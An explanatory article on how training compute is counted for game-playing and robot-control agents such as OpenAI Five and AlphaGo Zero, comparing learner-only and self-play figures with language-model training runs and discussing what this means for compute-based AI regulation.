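# Training compute of game-playing and robot control agents, compared with language models

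## What is being measured and what is being claimed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. It is the usual measure of an AI system's scale, and most discussion of it concerns language models, which learn by predicting text. Between 2017 and 2023, a few other systems learned by trial and error to play games or steer vehicles at or above the level of human experts.

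AlphaGo Zero, from the London laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go without studying any human games. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learned Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games without a built-in model of their rules. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players at StarCraft II, a real-time war game. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, in April 2019. Gran Turismo Sophy, from Sony AI, outraced leading human players of the driving simulator Gran Turismo. Swift, from the University of Zurich, flew a real racing drone and beat human champions.

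Such systems come up in arguments about AI policy. The podcast network TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute cited AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, as a program with significant autonomy in a narrow domain. A stronger claim is that developers achieved strong goal-directed agency with modest compute. If that is right, a rule that covers only the largest training runs could miss capable agents. But the claim is true on some meanings of "compute", "agency" and "modest" and doubtful on others.

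### The learning loop

All six agents learned by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts it to earn more reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this loop for OpenAI Five in enough detail to follow each step.

Training adjusts the agent's policy, a function that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each possible action. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network with about 159 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. On every fourth frame of a Dota 2 game, the game engine sends the network about 16,000 values describing what a human player could find out, such as the positions and health of units. One run through the network, called a forward pass, produces the probabilities, and the program draws an action from them. The engine then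 carries out the action and produces the next observation. A game of Dota 2 takes roughly 20,000 of these steps, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

The training program adjusts the policy to increase the reward. For OpenAI Five, the reward combined winning with smaller signals, such as gathering resources, which the team chose using its knowledge of the game. OpenAI Five trained through self-play, in which the newest version of the policy played itself in 80% of games and an older version in the rest. The simulator, the software that computes what happens after each action, was the game engine for OpenAI Five and a physics model of a drone in flight for Swift.

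Separate training machines then collect the recorded steps into large batches and compute a gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. After every 32 updates, they publish a new set of parameters. The machines that play the games fetch it and continue with a slightly better player on both sides. Berner and colleagues found that recorded experience quickly becomes less useful for training. In small-scale tests, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so they aimed to use it about once. The agent therefore has to keep playing for as long as it keeps learning, and any estimate of training compute depends on whether that play is counted.

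### Units and the two methods of estimation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is a speed. Papers on game agents often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a whole day:

10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the same conversion. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour and rounded it to 10^20. The rounding overstates the unit by about 16%, which is too little to matter here. Multiply-adds can cause a larger error. A multiply-add is a multiplication and an addition that a chip performs as one instruction. Some measuring software counts it as one operation and chip makers count it as two, so a comparison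 that ignores the difference can be wrong by a factor of two. Compute estimates usually count it as two.

When developers publish no total, there are two ways to reconstruct one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI systems, sets out both. The more exact method counts operations:

training compute ≈ operations in one forward pass × 3 × number of examples × passes over the data

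The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass that follows it. For each layer of the network, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the two passes together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone. In a language model, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), which gives the familiar rule that training compute is six times parameters times tokens. The multiplier varies slightly with the network's design. Epoch AI's formulas use 3.5 instead of 3 for recurrent networks, such as those in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which carry a memory from one step to the next.

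The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak when they wait for data from memory or from one another. The utilisation figure used in an estimate is usually a guess. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but it measured 30% to 75% in experiments on single graphics processors (GPUs).

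OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* applied both methods to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. For the operation count, it multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes over them and 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, then by two operations per multiply-add and by three to cover the forward and backward passes. It reported the result as 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, though the rounded inputs give slightly more. For the hardware estimate, it used the training time reported in the AlexNet paper, which was five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Two cards at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, running for 5.5 days at an assumed utilisation of 33%, give about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

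The two estimates differ by 7%, which is slightly closer than usual. OpenAI's two estimates for a 2016 system that searched for good neural network designs were 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI compared both methods on a few models and found that the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

AlexNet is also an easy case because its training data was a fixed set of photographs and both cards did the same job throughout. Counting operations for a self-play agent requires both the number of times the network ran to choose moves and the number of positions it learned from, and papers often give only one of these. A hardware estimate includes every listed chip, whatever its job, and uses a utilisation rate taken from image and language training, where chips seldom have to wait for a game to run.

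### What a count includes

A training-compute figure for a reinforcement-learning agent can have any of three scopes. The narrowest counts only learner compute, the operations that update the parameters. A wider one adds experience compute, the operations that run the network to choose actions while the agent gathers experience. The widest also includes simulator compute, the operations that run the game or the physics model.

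In language model pretraining, the three boundaries give nearly the same compute figure. People have already written the text and there is no game to run, so learner compute is nearly all of the computation. A figure in FLOP is therefore hard to misread, even if it doesn't specify a boundary.

For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues counted only the compute used for optimisation, to match the method of *AI and Compute*, and warned that this was "a relatively small portion" of the whole budget. Roughly 30% of the money went on GPUs that updated the parameters, 30% on GPUs that ran forward passes to choose actions, 30% on CPUs that ran the game, and 10% on overheads such as the machines that coordinated the system and rated its skill.

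Those are shares of cost, which differ from shares of operations. Choosing an action takes one forward pass and learning from it takes the equivalent of three, so if each piece of experience is used about once, experience compute should be about a third of learner compute. Yet the GPUs that chose actions cost about as much as the GPUs that learned from them. The GPUs choosing actions worked in small batches of about 60, in a tight loop with the game engine, and were probably idle much of the time. Including experience would therefore multiply a learner-only figure for OpenAI Five by about 1.3 if measured in operations and about 2 if measured in money.

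Tree search can greatly widen the gap between experience compute and learner compute. AlphaGo Zero looked ahead through many possible continuations before each move, in training as well as in matches, and its network evaluated the positions it reached. Suppose an agent evaluates 300 positions for every move it plays and then learns from each move once. Experience compute is then 300 forward passes per move, while learning takes the equivalent of three, so experience compute is a hundred times learner compute. A learner-only figure would correctly count the compute used for updates but leave out 99% of the network's total compute.

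The simulator's share of compute depends on the game. The rules of Go take almost no compute to apply. Dota 2's game logic runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and Berner and colleagues left out the graphics during training because drawing every frame would have increased their resource needs "many-fold". *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes standard speed tests for training hardware, notes that many reinforcement-learning problems spend most of their time in computations unrelated to machine learning. The benchmark's designers chose a small version of Go for their reinforcement-learning test partly to avoid this. Simulator compute is also hard to express in FLOP, since much of a game engine's work is logic and bookkeeping rather than floating-point arithmetic, and published totals generally omit it.

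Analysts have not always said which computation they counted. OpenAI's worked calculation for DQN, DeepMind's Atari player of 2013, multiplies five million updates by 32 examples each and by the compute for a forward and a backward pass. It omits the compute for choosing moves and running the Atari games, so it is a learner-only count, although the text does not label it as one.

The same ambiguity now applies to language models, because developers increasingly finish training them with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a problem and is rewarded for good ones. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model generates and six for each token it learns from. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) uses nearly the same formula and reports generation and optimisation in separate columns. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning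 for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) plots its comparisons against update operations alone. Leaving out generation is tolerable when the model learns from everything it generates, since generation then adds at most a third to the compute used for updates. The omission is larger when most attempts are discarded. In the accounting of *Reuse your FLOPs*, a problem that takes R attempts before one succeeds requires R times as much compute for sampling.

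Nearly all published figures, for agents and language models alike, cover the final training run but not the trial runs, false starts and tuning that came before it. Epoch AI recommends this practice, partly because developers seldom report how much compute the earlier attempts used. The figures also exclude run-time compute, which the finished agent uses when it plays.

### How wrong the estimates may be

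In *AI and Compute*, OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 to 3 of the true value. Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,500 models, classes its estimates by confidence. A "Confident" entry should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" entry within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" entry within a factor of about 30. Its documentation describes these ranges as 90% intervals, so about one entry in ten should fall outside its range even if the grading is sound. An entry is rated Confident if the developers reported the compute, or if the only assumption is something like an ordinary utilisation rate. The documentation's example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4, whose estimate relies on second-hand accounts of the hardware and training time.

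These bands are wide, but differences between models are often wider. An error of a factor of 3 hardly matters when one training run used ten thousand times as much compute as another, but it matters a great deal when the ratio is two. The bands also cover only the error in estimating a given quantity. They don't account for the choice of whether to include self-play, which alone changed the result by a factor of a hundred in the tree-search example above.

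### What counts as agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to imitate human text does not, though further training usually gives it goals of a kind. All six agents are goal-directed by this definition, but so is a very bad chess program, because the definition doesn't measure an agent's strength.

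Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer something finer. They divide agency into four dimensions and grade each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity rises from a single goal that the system pursues directly, through goals that it must break into subgoals and balance against one another, to goals that it sets for itself. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. They then grade four systems:

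| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy, because it chose its moves without supervision, and last on every other measure. They rate its goal complexity low because it pursues a single goal, maximizing its chance of winning, although it does so through a complex sequence of actions.

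Some of this is an artefact of the scheme's purpose, which is to guide regulation, so efficacy measures how much a system could change the world that people live in. A system confined to a simulated environment cannot score above 3 on efficacy, however well it plays, while a drone like Swift, which acts on physical objects, would start at 3. Playing strength hardly affects the grades, and AlphaGo's would be much the same if it had lost most of its matches. But the claim about compute carries weight because these systems won against opponents who were trying to stop them. That claim therefore depends on effectiveness, which is how reliably a system achieves its goal when something resists it.

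Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using the number of steps in a plan as a proxy for the complexity of a goal. By that measure, Dota 2, with its 20,000 steps, has a far more complex goal than Go, even though each game has a single aim.

A second definition of autonomy would rank the agents differently. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, cites a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, under which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By this definition, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, is more autonomous than AlphaStar, which used records of human play, or OpenAI Five, whose programmers scripted the order in which heroes bought their items.

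Agency is the degree to which a system acts on its own, over many steps and despite obstacles, to bring about a goal. It is better to treat generality separately, because a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. If "strong agency" implicitly included generality, all six agents would fail and there would be nothing left to test.

### Two readings of "modest"

The agents' training compute is easier to call modest by today's standard, which compares them with current language models. Epoch AI, in a summary with data up to late 2025, names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. After five years at that rate, the largest run uses more than 3,000 times as much compute as the largest run at the start. Any fixed amount eventually becomes modest,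 so this reading partly reflects how much the rest of the field has grown. It still matters in practice, because what a developer can afford now depends on current budgets and chips, and many more groups today may be able to pay for a run that only a large company could afford in 2017.

"Modest for its time" is a harder test, which an agent meets only if its developers did not need an unusual amount of compute when they built it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis gives a sense of what counted as modest then. It listed notable results that had used "modest amounts of compute", and the largest of them, from the paper that introduced the transformer design behind modern language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. The same analysis put AlphaGo Zero at the high end, with 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet.

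*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles figures for 123 milestone systems and dates the start of a new "large-scale era" to AlphaGo in late 2015. It found no consistent trend among game-playing systems, which include both flagship projects of large companies and much smaller efforts. The systems it set aside for using exceptionally little compute for their date often came from new domains, such as poker and the card game Hanabi. An agent at one end of this range is a poor guide to an agent at the other, so this reading has to be tested agent by agent.

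The two readings also support different conclusions about policy. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that a compute limit is a sound basis for regulation only as long as slightly more compute never makes a system much more dangerous and new methods do not produce the same abilities with far less compute. An agent trained with modest compute for its time would be direct evidence against such a limit, while one whose compute is modest only by today's standard supports the weaker conclusion that a limit set high enough to single out current language models will miss some older and narrower systems.

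Operations are not interchangeable under either reading. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the same compute yields different amounts of capability at different stages of training a single language model. The difference is surely greater between a Go program and a language model. Even if the Go program took a thousandth of the language model's training compute, that amount might not produce a comparable agent for some other task.

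## OpenAI Five: a training run whose operations were logged

Of the six agents, OpenAI Five has the best-documented training compute. Its developers knew how many updates the training machines had made and measured how many operations each update took, so they did not have to estimate utilisation. Berner and colleagues calculated that training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, by April 13, 2019, when OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG. Training continued for nine more days, bringing the total to 820 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures include only learner compute.

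### The network and the machines

A Dota 2 team has five players, each controlling one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five ran five copies of its network, one for each hero. The copies had the same parameters and received almost the same information, but each kept its own memory of the game. The network stored this memory in an LSTM, a kind of recurrent layer, which had 4,096 units and contained 84% of the network's 159 million parameters.

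Most of the computation ran on three pools of machines on Google's cloud service. Between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs ran the games, 500 to 1,440 GPUs ran forward passes to choose actions, and 480 to 1,536 GPUs updated the parameters. The system had been smaller just before the run began. In June 2018, The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported 128,000 CPU cores and 256 Nvidia P100 GPUs.

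Berner and colleagues slowed the games to about half their normal speed because they could then run slightly more than twice as many in parallel. They also let each game continue while the network computed an action, so the agent always acted on an observation that was one step, or 0.13 seconds, out of date.

Each learner GPU processed 120 samples of 16 consecutive steps, and the system averaged the gradients from all the GPUs before updating the parameters. With 1,536 GPUs, one update used 1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 steps of play, each with a decision for all five heroes.

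The run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. Berner and colleagues count only 180 days of those ten months as training, because the team sometimes restarted the run or went back to an earlier version. OpenAI estimated that the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by the time it played OG.

### Counting the operations

The amount of work in an update changed during the run, so Berner and colleagues split the run into segments. A new segment began whenever they changed the batch size or performed a major "surgery", their word for altering the network or the game partway through training. They then added up the segments:

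learner compute = sum over segments of (32 × iterations × number of learner GPUs × operations per update on each GPU)

An iteration is a block of 32 updates. The last term came from a profiling tool in TensorFlow, the software that ran the network. The tool counts the floating-point operations in one update, so time a GPU spends waiting for data does not add to the total.

The network started with 43 million parameters and grew to 157 million in late August 2018, when the team doubled the width of the LSTM. The number of learner GPUs also varied by a factor of three. With both changes, an update in one segment could take roughly ten times as many operations as an update in another.

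Berner and colleagues put the error at 5% to 10% and called that estimate "very crude". About half of the error comes from deciding what to count. The profiler includes operations that only log statistics or check for invalid numbers, as well as side predictions, such as the chance of winning, that the agent did not need in order to play. It leaves out computation on the learner machines' CPUs. The rest comes from using a simplified history of the run instead of tracking every crash and restart. The total error is much smaller than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its most reliable class of estimates.

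OpenAI's earlier figures were much rougher. In a post about an exhibition match, OpenAI (2018) estimated the compute used to train earlier versions of the system, then corrected the numbers in April 2019 after a more rigorous analysis. The figure for the June 6, 2018 version fell from 40 petaflop/s-days to 11, so OpenAI had overestimated the compute of its own training run by nearly a factor of four. The corrected figure for the August 5 version is 35 petaflop/s-days. That version beat a team that included four people who had played professionally, with less than a twentieth of the compute used for the version that beat OG.

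### Adding what the count leaves out

If the learners used each sample once, experience compute adds about a third to the 770 petaflop/s-days:

770 × 4/3 ≈ 1,030 petaflop/s-days ≈ 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP

The team aimed to use each sample once, and tracked how closely it met that target by dividing the rate at which the learner GPUs consumed samples by the rate at which the games supplied them. This ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7 as the relative speeds of the machine pools fluctuated. The forward passes would add 42% to learner compute at 0.8 and 12% at 2.7, so the corrected total lies between about 860 and 1,090 petaflop/s-days. Games against older versions of the policy would raise the addition from 33% to about 37%, because the older version's moves needed forward passes but presumably gave the learners nothing to train on. None of these adjustments changes the order of magnitude.

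Updating the parameters took only about 30% of the budget, so the whole run cost about 3.3 times as much as the part that the published figure covers. The whole run used only 1.3 times as many operations as that part.

Part of the difference is probably due to idle time on the GPUs that chose actions. Much of the rest is probably due to the game logic run on CPUs, which adds little to a count of floating-point operations. The figure of about 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP is the right one to compare with the arithmetic in a language model's training run, but it is a poor guide to who could have afforded the project.

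*Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work* (Sherwood News) quotes an August 2017 email in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Microsoft that the next phase of the Dota 2 work would need compute worth something like $300 million at list prices. Microsoft had already supplied $60 million worth for $10 million. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive replied that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. Altman made the request almost a year before the run started, so his figure can't serve as an estimate of what OpenAI Five cost. But Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, considered the work too expensive to subsidise, so it is hard to call the project modest for its time.

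In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI Five ranks among the top three training runs of its time by number of processors. That ranking is based on 1,536 processors, which includes only the learner GPUs. Epoch AI also lists the run's training compute as 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the learner-only figure without the extra third.

### Surgery, and where the run begins

During the ten-month training run, Valve, the developer of Dota 2, released versions with changed rules, heroes and items, and the team kept adding observations and actions that it had left out at first. Many such changes alter the size or meaning of the network's inputs, and the usual response is to train a new network from scratch. The team wanted to keep the old one, so it built tools for modifying a trained network without making it play worse.

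Widening an ordinary layer shows how this works. Suppose that one layer computes y = W₁x + b₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + b₂. To add units to y, the team gave them random incoming weights, R, and outgoing weights of zero:

new W₁ = [W₁ ; R], new W₂ = [W₂ , 0]

The new units produce outputs from the start, but the next layer multiplies them by zero, so z does not change. Training then moves those weights away from zero if the new units are useful. A new observation is added the same way, with zero weights on the added inputs.

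The LSTM was harder to widen because its memory feeds back into itself. Random weights of normal size would have disrupted the agent's play, and weights of zero would have kept the new units identical. The team therefore used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's skill.

When the team first let the policy decide when to use "buyback", which revives a dead hero for gold, the policy used it badly and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to the mistakes. The team found that it had to phase in new actions by gradually raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%.

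In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) describe a tool that automatically identifies which weights can be kept. It traces which input features reach which parameters in the old and new networks, compares the results and marks the parameters that need new values. They tested it by adding 12 features per hero to the network that had played OG, and it carried over 98.68% of the parameters.

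The team performed about 20 major surgeries. Training from scratch to the same level took about two months, so Raiman and colleagues calculate that retraining after every surgery would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Berner and colleagues give the same comparison but call it naive, since without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes.

Surgery also makes it unclear when the training run started. Berner and colleagues date the first iteration to June 30, 2018, but OpenAI's August 2018 post traces the parameters back through six revisions of the system to June 9. Those three weeks hardly affect the total, since the August 5 version had used only 35 petaflop/s-days altogether.

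The bigger difficulty is deciding which training to count. Suppose a team trains an agent for five months, changes the game and trains for five more. If it starts again from scratch after the change, it can by convention report only the second five months. If it uses surgery to keep training the existing agent, it reports all ten, although both routes use the same amount of compute. OpenAI Five's figure therefore includes months of experimentation that most developers would leave out, because Berner and colleagues could not afford separate tests and tried new training settings on the main run. However, the figure counts the iterations that led to the final agent, so it presumably omits training that the team discarded when it went back to an earlier version. Berner and colleagues advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt".

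### Rerun

That caveat does not apply to the team's second agent, Rerun. The team trained it from random weights between May 18 and July 12, 2019, with the final version of the game and the final network design, and without surgery. Training used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of learner compute, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

| Run | Learner compute (petaflop/s-days) | Learner compute (FLOP) | With experience compute (FLOP) |
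|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, at the match with OG | 770 ± 50 | 6.7 × 10^22 | about 8.9 × 10^22 |
| OpenAI Five, at shutdown | 820 ± 50 | 7.1 × 10^22 | about 9.4 × 10^22 |
| Rerun | 150 ± 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | about 1.7 × 10^22 |

Rerun is a good test of the two standard ways of estimating compute from published details because it kept the same network, batch size and number of GPUs. It ran for at least 56,000 iterations of 32 updates, and each update covered 983,040 steps for each of five heroes, for a total of about 8.8 × 10^12 decisions. With two operations per parameter for the forward pass and the multiplier of 3.5 for recurrent networks, the operation count comes to 9.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

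If Rerun's 512 learner GPUs were P100s, like those of 2018, with a peak speed of about 10^13 FLOP/s each, they would have performed 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 55 days at 40% utilisation. This hardware estimate and the operation count are both about three-quarters of the logged figure, so an outsider with these details would have come close. The operation count should be somewhat low, because parts of the network apply the same weights to many units in the game and so perform more than two operations per parameter.

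The original run used about five times as much compute as Rerun. Once the game and the training recipe were settled, reaching OpenAI Five's level took no more than about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of learner compute. The requirement was probably lower, since Rerun ended up well ahead of the original and was still improving when the team stopped it. The original had levelled off at a lower level of play, so surgery seems to have reduced the agent's skill somewhat as well as increasing the compute used.

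Both runs used the same learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, so the saving should not be credited to a better one. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) list Rerun in a table of efficiency gains as a fivefold improvement in two months, but they add that a "hard to pin portion" of the original run's extra compute came from changes to the game.

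Batch size may account for another part of OpenAI Five's extra compute. In small tests early in training, Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times as large reached the same skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, so it used about three times as much compute. OpenAI Five's batches were up to three times as large as Rerun's, so some of the extra compute may only have made training faster. But the researchers suspected that large batches waste less compute later in training.

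Rerun also depended on what the team had learned from the first run. During that run, the team made many experimental changes to the settings, while Rerun followed a planned schedule that varied only four of them. Rerun's game interface, choice of observations and network design also came from the earlier work. Berner and colleagues say that they could not have trained Rerun first.

The rerun made every item available from the start, including Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies and can pass to the enemy. This item made the agents play worse and worse. The original run had introduced it only late in training and had no such trouble. The team had to repeat the experiment with the item banned before skill kept rising.

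Rerun's figure is the better estimate of the compute needed to reach this level of play with a known training method. The original run's figure is closer to what the first developer had to use, though it still leaves out the separate trials and false starts.

Both figures are for a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The compute needed for the full game is uncertain. In small tests, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower at first, and Berner and colleagues guessed that the same might hold at full scale. But OpenAI reported that when the team spent several weeks of the main project training with up to 25 heroes, the system's play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and was improving too slowly to be ready for the match against OG.

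## AlphaGo Zero, MuZero and AlphaStar: estimates from published training details

DeepMind did not publish total training compute for AlphaGo Zero, MuZero or AlphaStar, so outsiders have estimated it from the games, batches and chips listed in its papers. For AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's 2018 analysis gives about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and Epoch AI's current table gives 6.5 × 10^20. Both figures can be derived from the same paper, but OpenAI's is about 240 times as large, almost entirely because it includes the games that the program played against itself.

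### Self-play with tree search

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position with the recent moves and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how a tree search uses these outputs to find better moves, and how training then brings the network's outputs closer to the search results.

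Before each move, the program runs a series of simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree of continuations, at each point choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability that the network gave the move, and N is the number of times earlier simulations have tried it. The bonus U is larger for moves with a high P and a low N, which steers the search towards them. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path. Each simulation therefore requires about one forward pass.

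After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and draws its move from them. These are usually much better than the network's own first guess, p. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, z, and the program stores every position together with its π and z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

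where v is the network's prediction of the winner. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

AlphaGo Zero relies heavily on search, both in training and in play. Silver and colleagues rated several programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. When it played the network's most probable move without search, it scored 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

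### Two counts for one run

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, once for three days and once, with a larger network, for about 40 days. Published compute figures usually refer to the longer run. Its network had 40 residual blocks, each containing two convolutional layers, and each layer applied 256 small filters, 3 × 3 points in size, across the 19 × 19 board. By the standard formula for such layers, which Epoch AI gives in its estimation guide, one layer takes

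2 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 19 × 19 ≈ 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP

and 80 layers take about 3.4 × 10^10. That is the price of evaluating one position.

During the 40 days, the program played 29 million games against itself. If a game lasted about 200 moves and the program ran 1,600 simulations before each, the self-play took

29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The learner, meanwhile, processed 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. With the usual factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, the updates took

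3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

Experience compute was therefore about 490 times learner compute. Self-play produced about 5.8 billion positions and the learner processed 6.3 billion, so the learner used each position about once. The difference in compute comes from the 1,600 forward passes that self-play ran to choose each move.

The least certain input is the number of simulations. Silver and colleagues report 1,600 for the three-day run, and this estimate assumes that the longer run used the same setting. The shorter run produced 4.9 million games with a network half as deep, so its self-play took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 8.9 × 10^21 a day. At 1,600 simulations, the longer run comes to 7.9 × 10^21 a day. The two rates are close, which supports the assumption if DeepMind used roughly the same pool of machines for both runs, as seems likely. At 800 simulations,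 the longer run would have used less than half as much compute per day as the shorter one.

The paper doesn't give the size of that pool. AlphaGo Zero used the "single machine" with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play its evaluation matches, but this machine is sometimes mistaken for the whole pool. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an online analysis, calculates how many such machines the three-day run would have needed. At 0.4 seconds a move and 211 moves a game, 4.9 million games take about 414 million seconds of play, which would require 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs, for three days.

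This makes it possible to check the operation count against the hardware. A machine that runs 1,600 passes of the smaller network every 0.4 seconds performs about 6.8 × 10^13 operations per second, or 1.7 × 10^13 per TPU. First-generation TPUs had a peak of about 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second, at low numerical precision, so utilization would have been about 18%. In an estimate of AI companies' research spending, Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning of language models, because generating experience uses chips less efficiently than updating parameters does. The self-play count is therefore plausible for the machines of the time.

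### Why the published figures disagree

OpenAI's 2018 analysis has no worked example for AlphaGo Zero. The number usually quoted from its chart is about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The headline figure of 300,000 times AlexNet's compute (0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days) gives a similar total, between 1,620 and 1,740 petaflop/s-days. Counting only parameter updates gives a far smaller total, so OpenAI must have included self-play.

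OpenAI's figure is still only half of the 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP calculated above. Half of that total is 1,830 petaflop/s-days. Counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two would explain the gap, but OpenAI's stated method counts two, and the match may be a coincidence. A factor of two is in any case within the accuracy OpenAI aimed for.

The more awkward problem is that OpenAI's chart does not count the same parts of training for every system. Its total for DQN, the early Atari player, leaves out the compute used to play the games, which matters little because DQN chose its moves without a tree search. Its figure for AlphaGo Zero, the chart's most prominent point, must be almost entirely self-play compute. Berner and colleagues meant their total for OpenAI Five to be comparable with the chart, but it covers only the learner, so it is not comparable with the AlphaGo Zero figure.

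Epoch AI has lowered its estimate for AlphaGo Zero. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and named AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, both DeepMind Go programs, as the first to exceed that threshold. Epoch AI's current table gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Master. The AlphaGo Zero figure matches the compute counted for parameter updates to two digits, so Epoch AI almost certainly replaced a total that was mostly self-play with the compute for those updates alone.

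Epoch AI has not explained the change in its public documentation. Its *Changelog* has three entries, dated June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, and none mentions AlphaGo Zero. The June 2024 entry does list changes to the section on estimating compute, *Estimation*. In that section, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware, but gives no rule for agents that produce their own training examples. Applying its operation-count formula as written to AlphaGo Zero gives 6.5 × 10^20. The revision may have come from this calculation, but that is a guess, and Epoch AI's notes on individual database entries may give another reason.

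The same table lists AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, with 5,064 processors and only 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. About 5,000 of those processors generated self-play games, and the FLOP figure appears to leave out their work.

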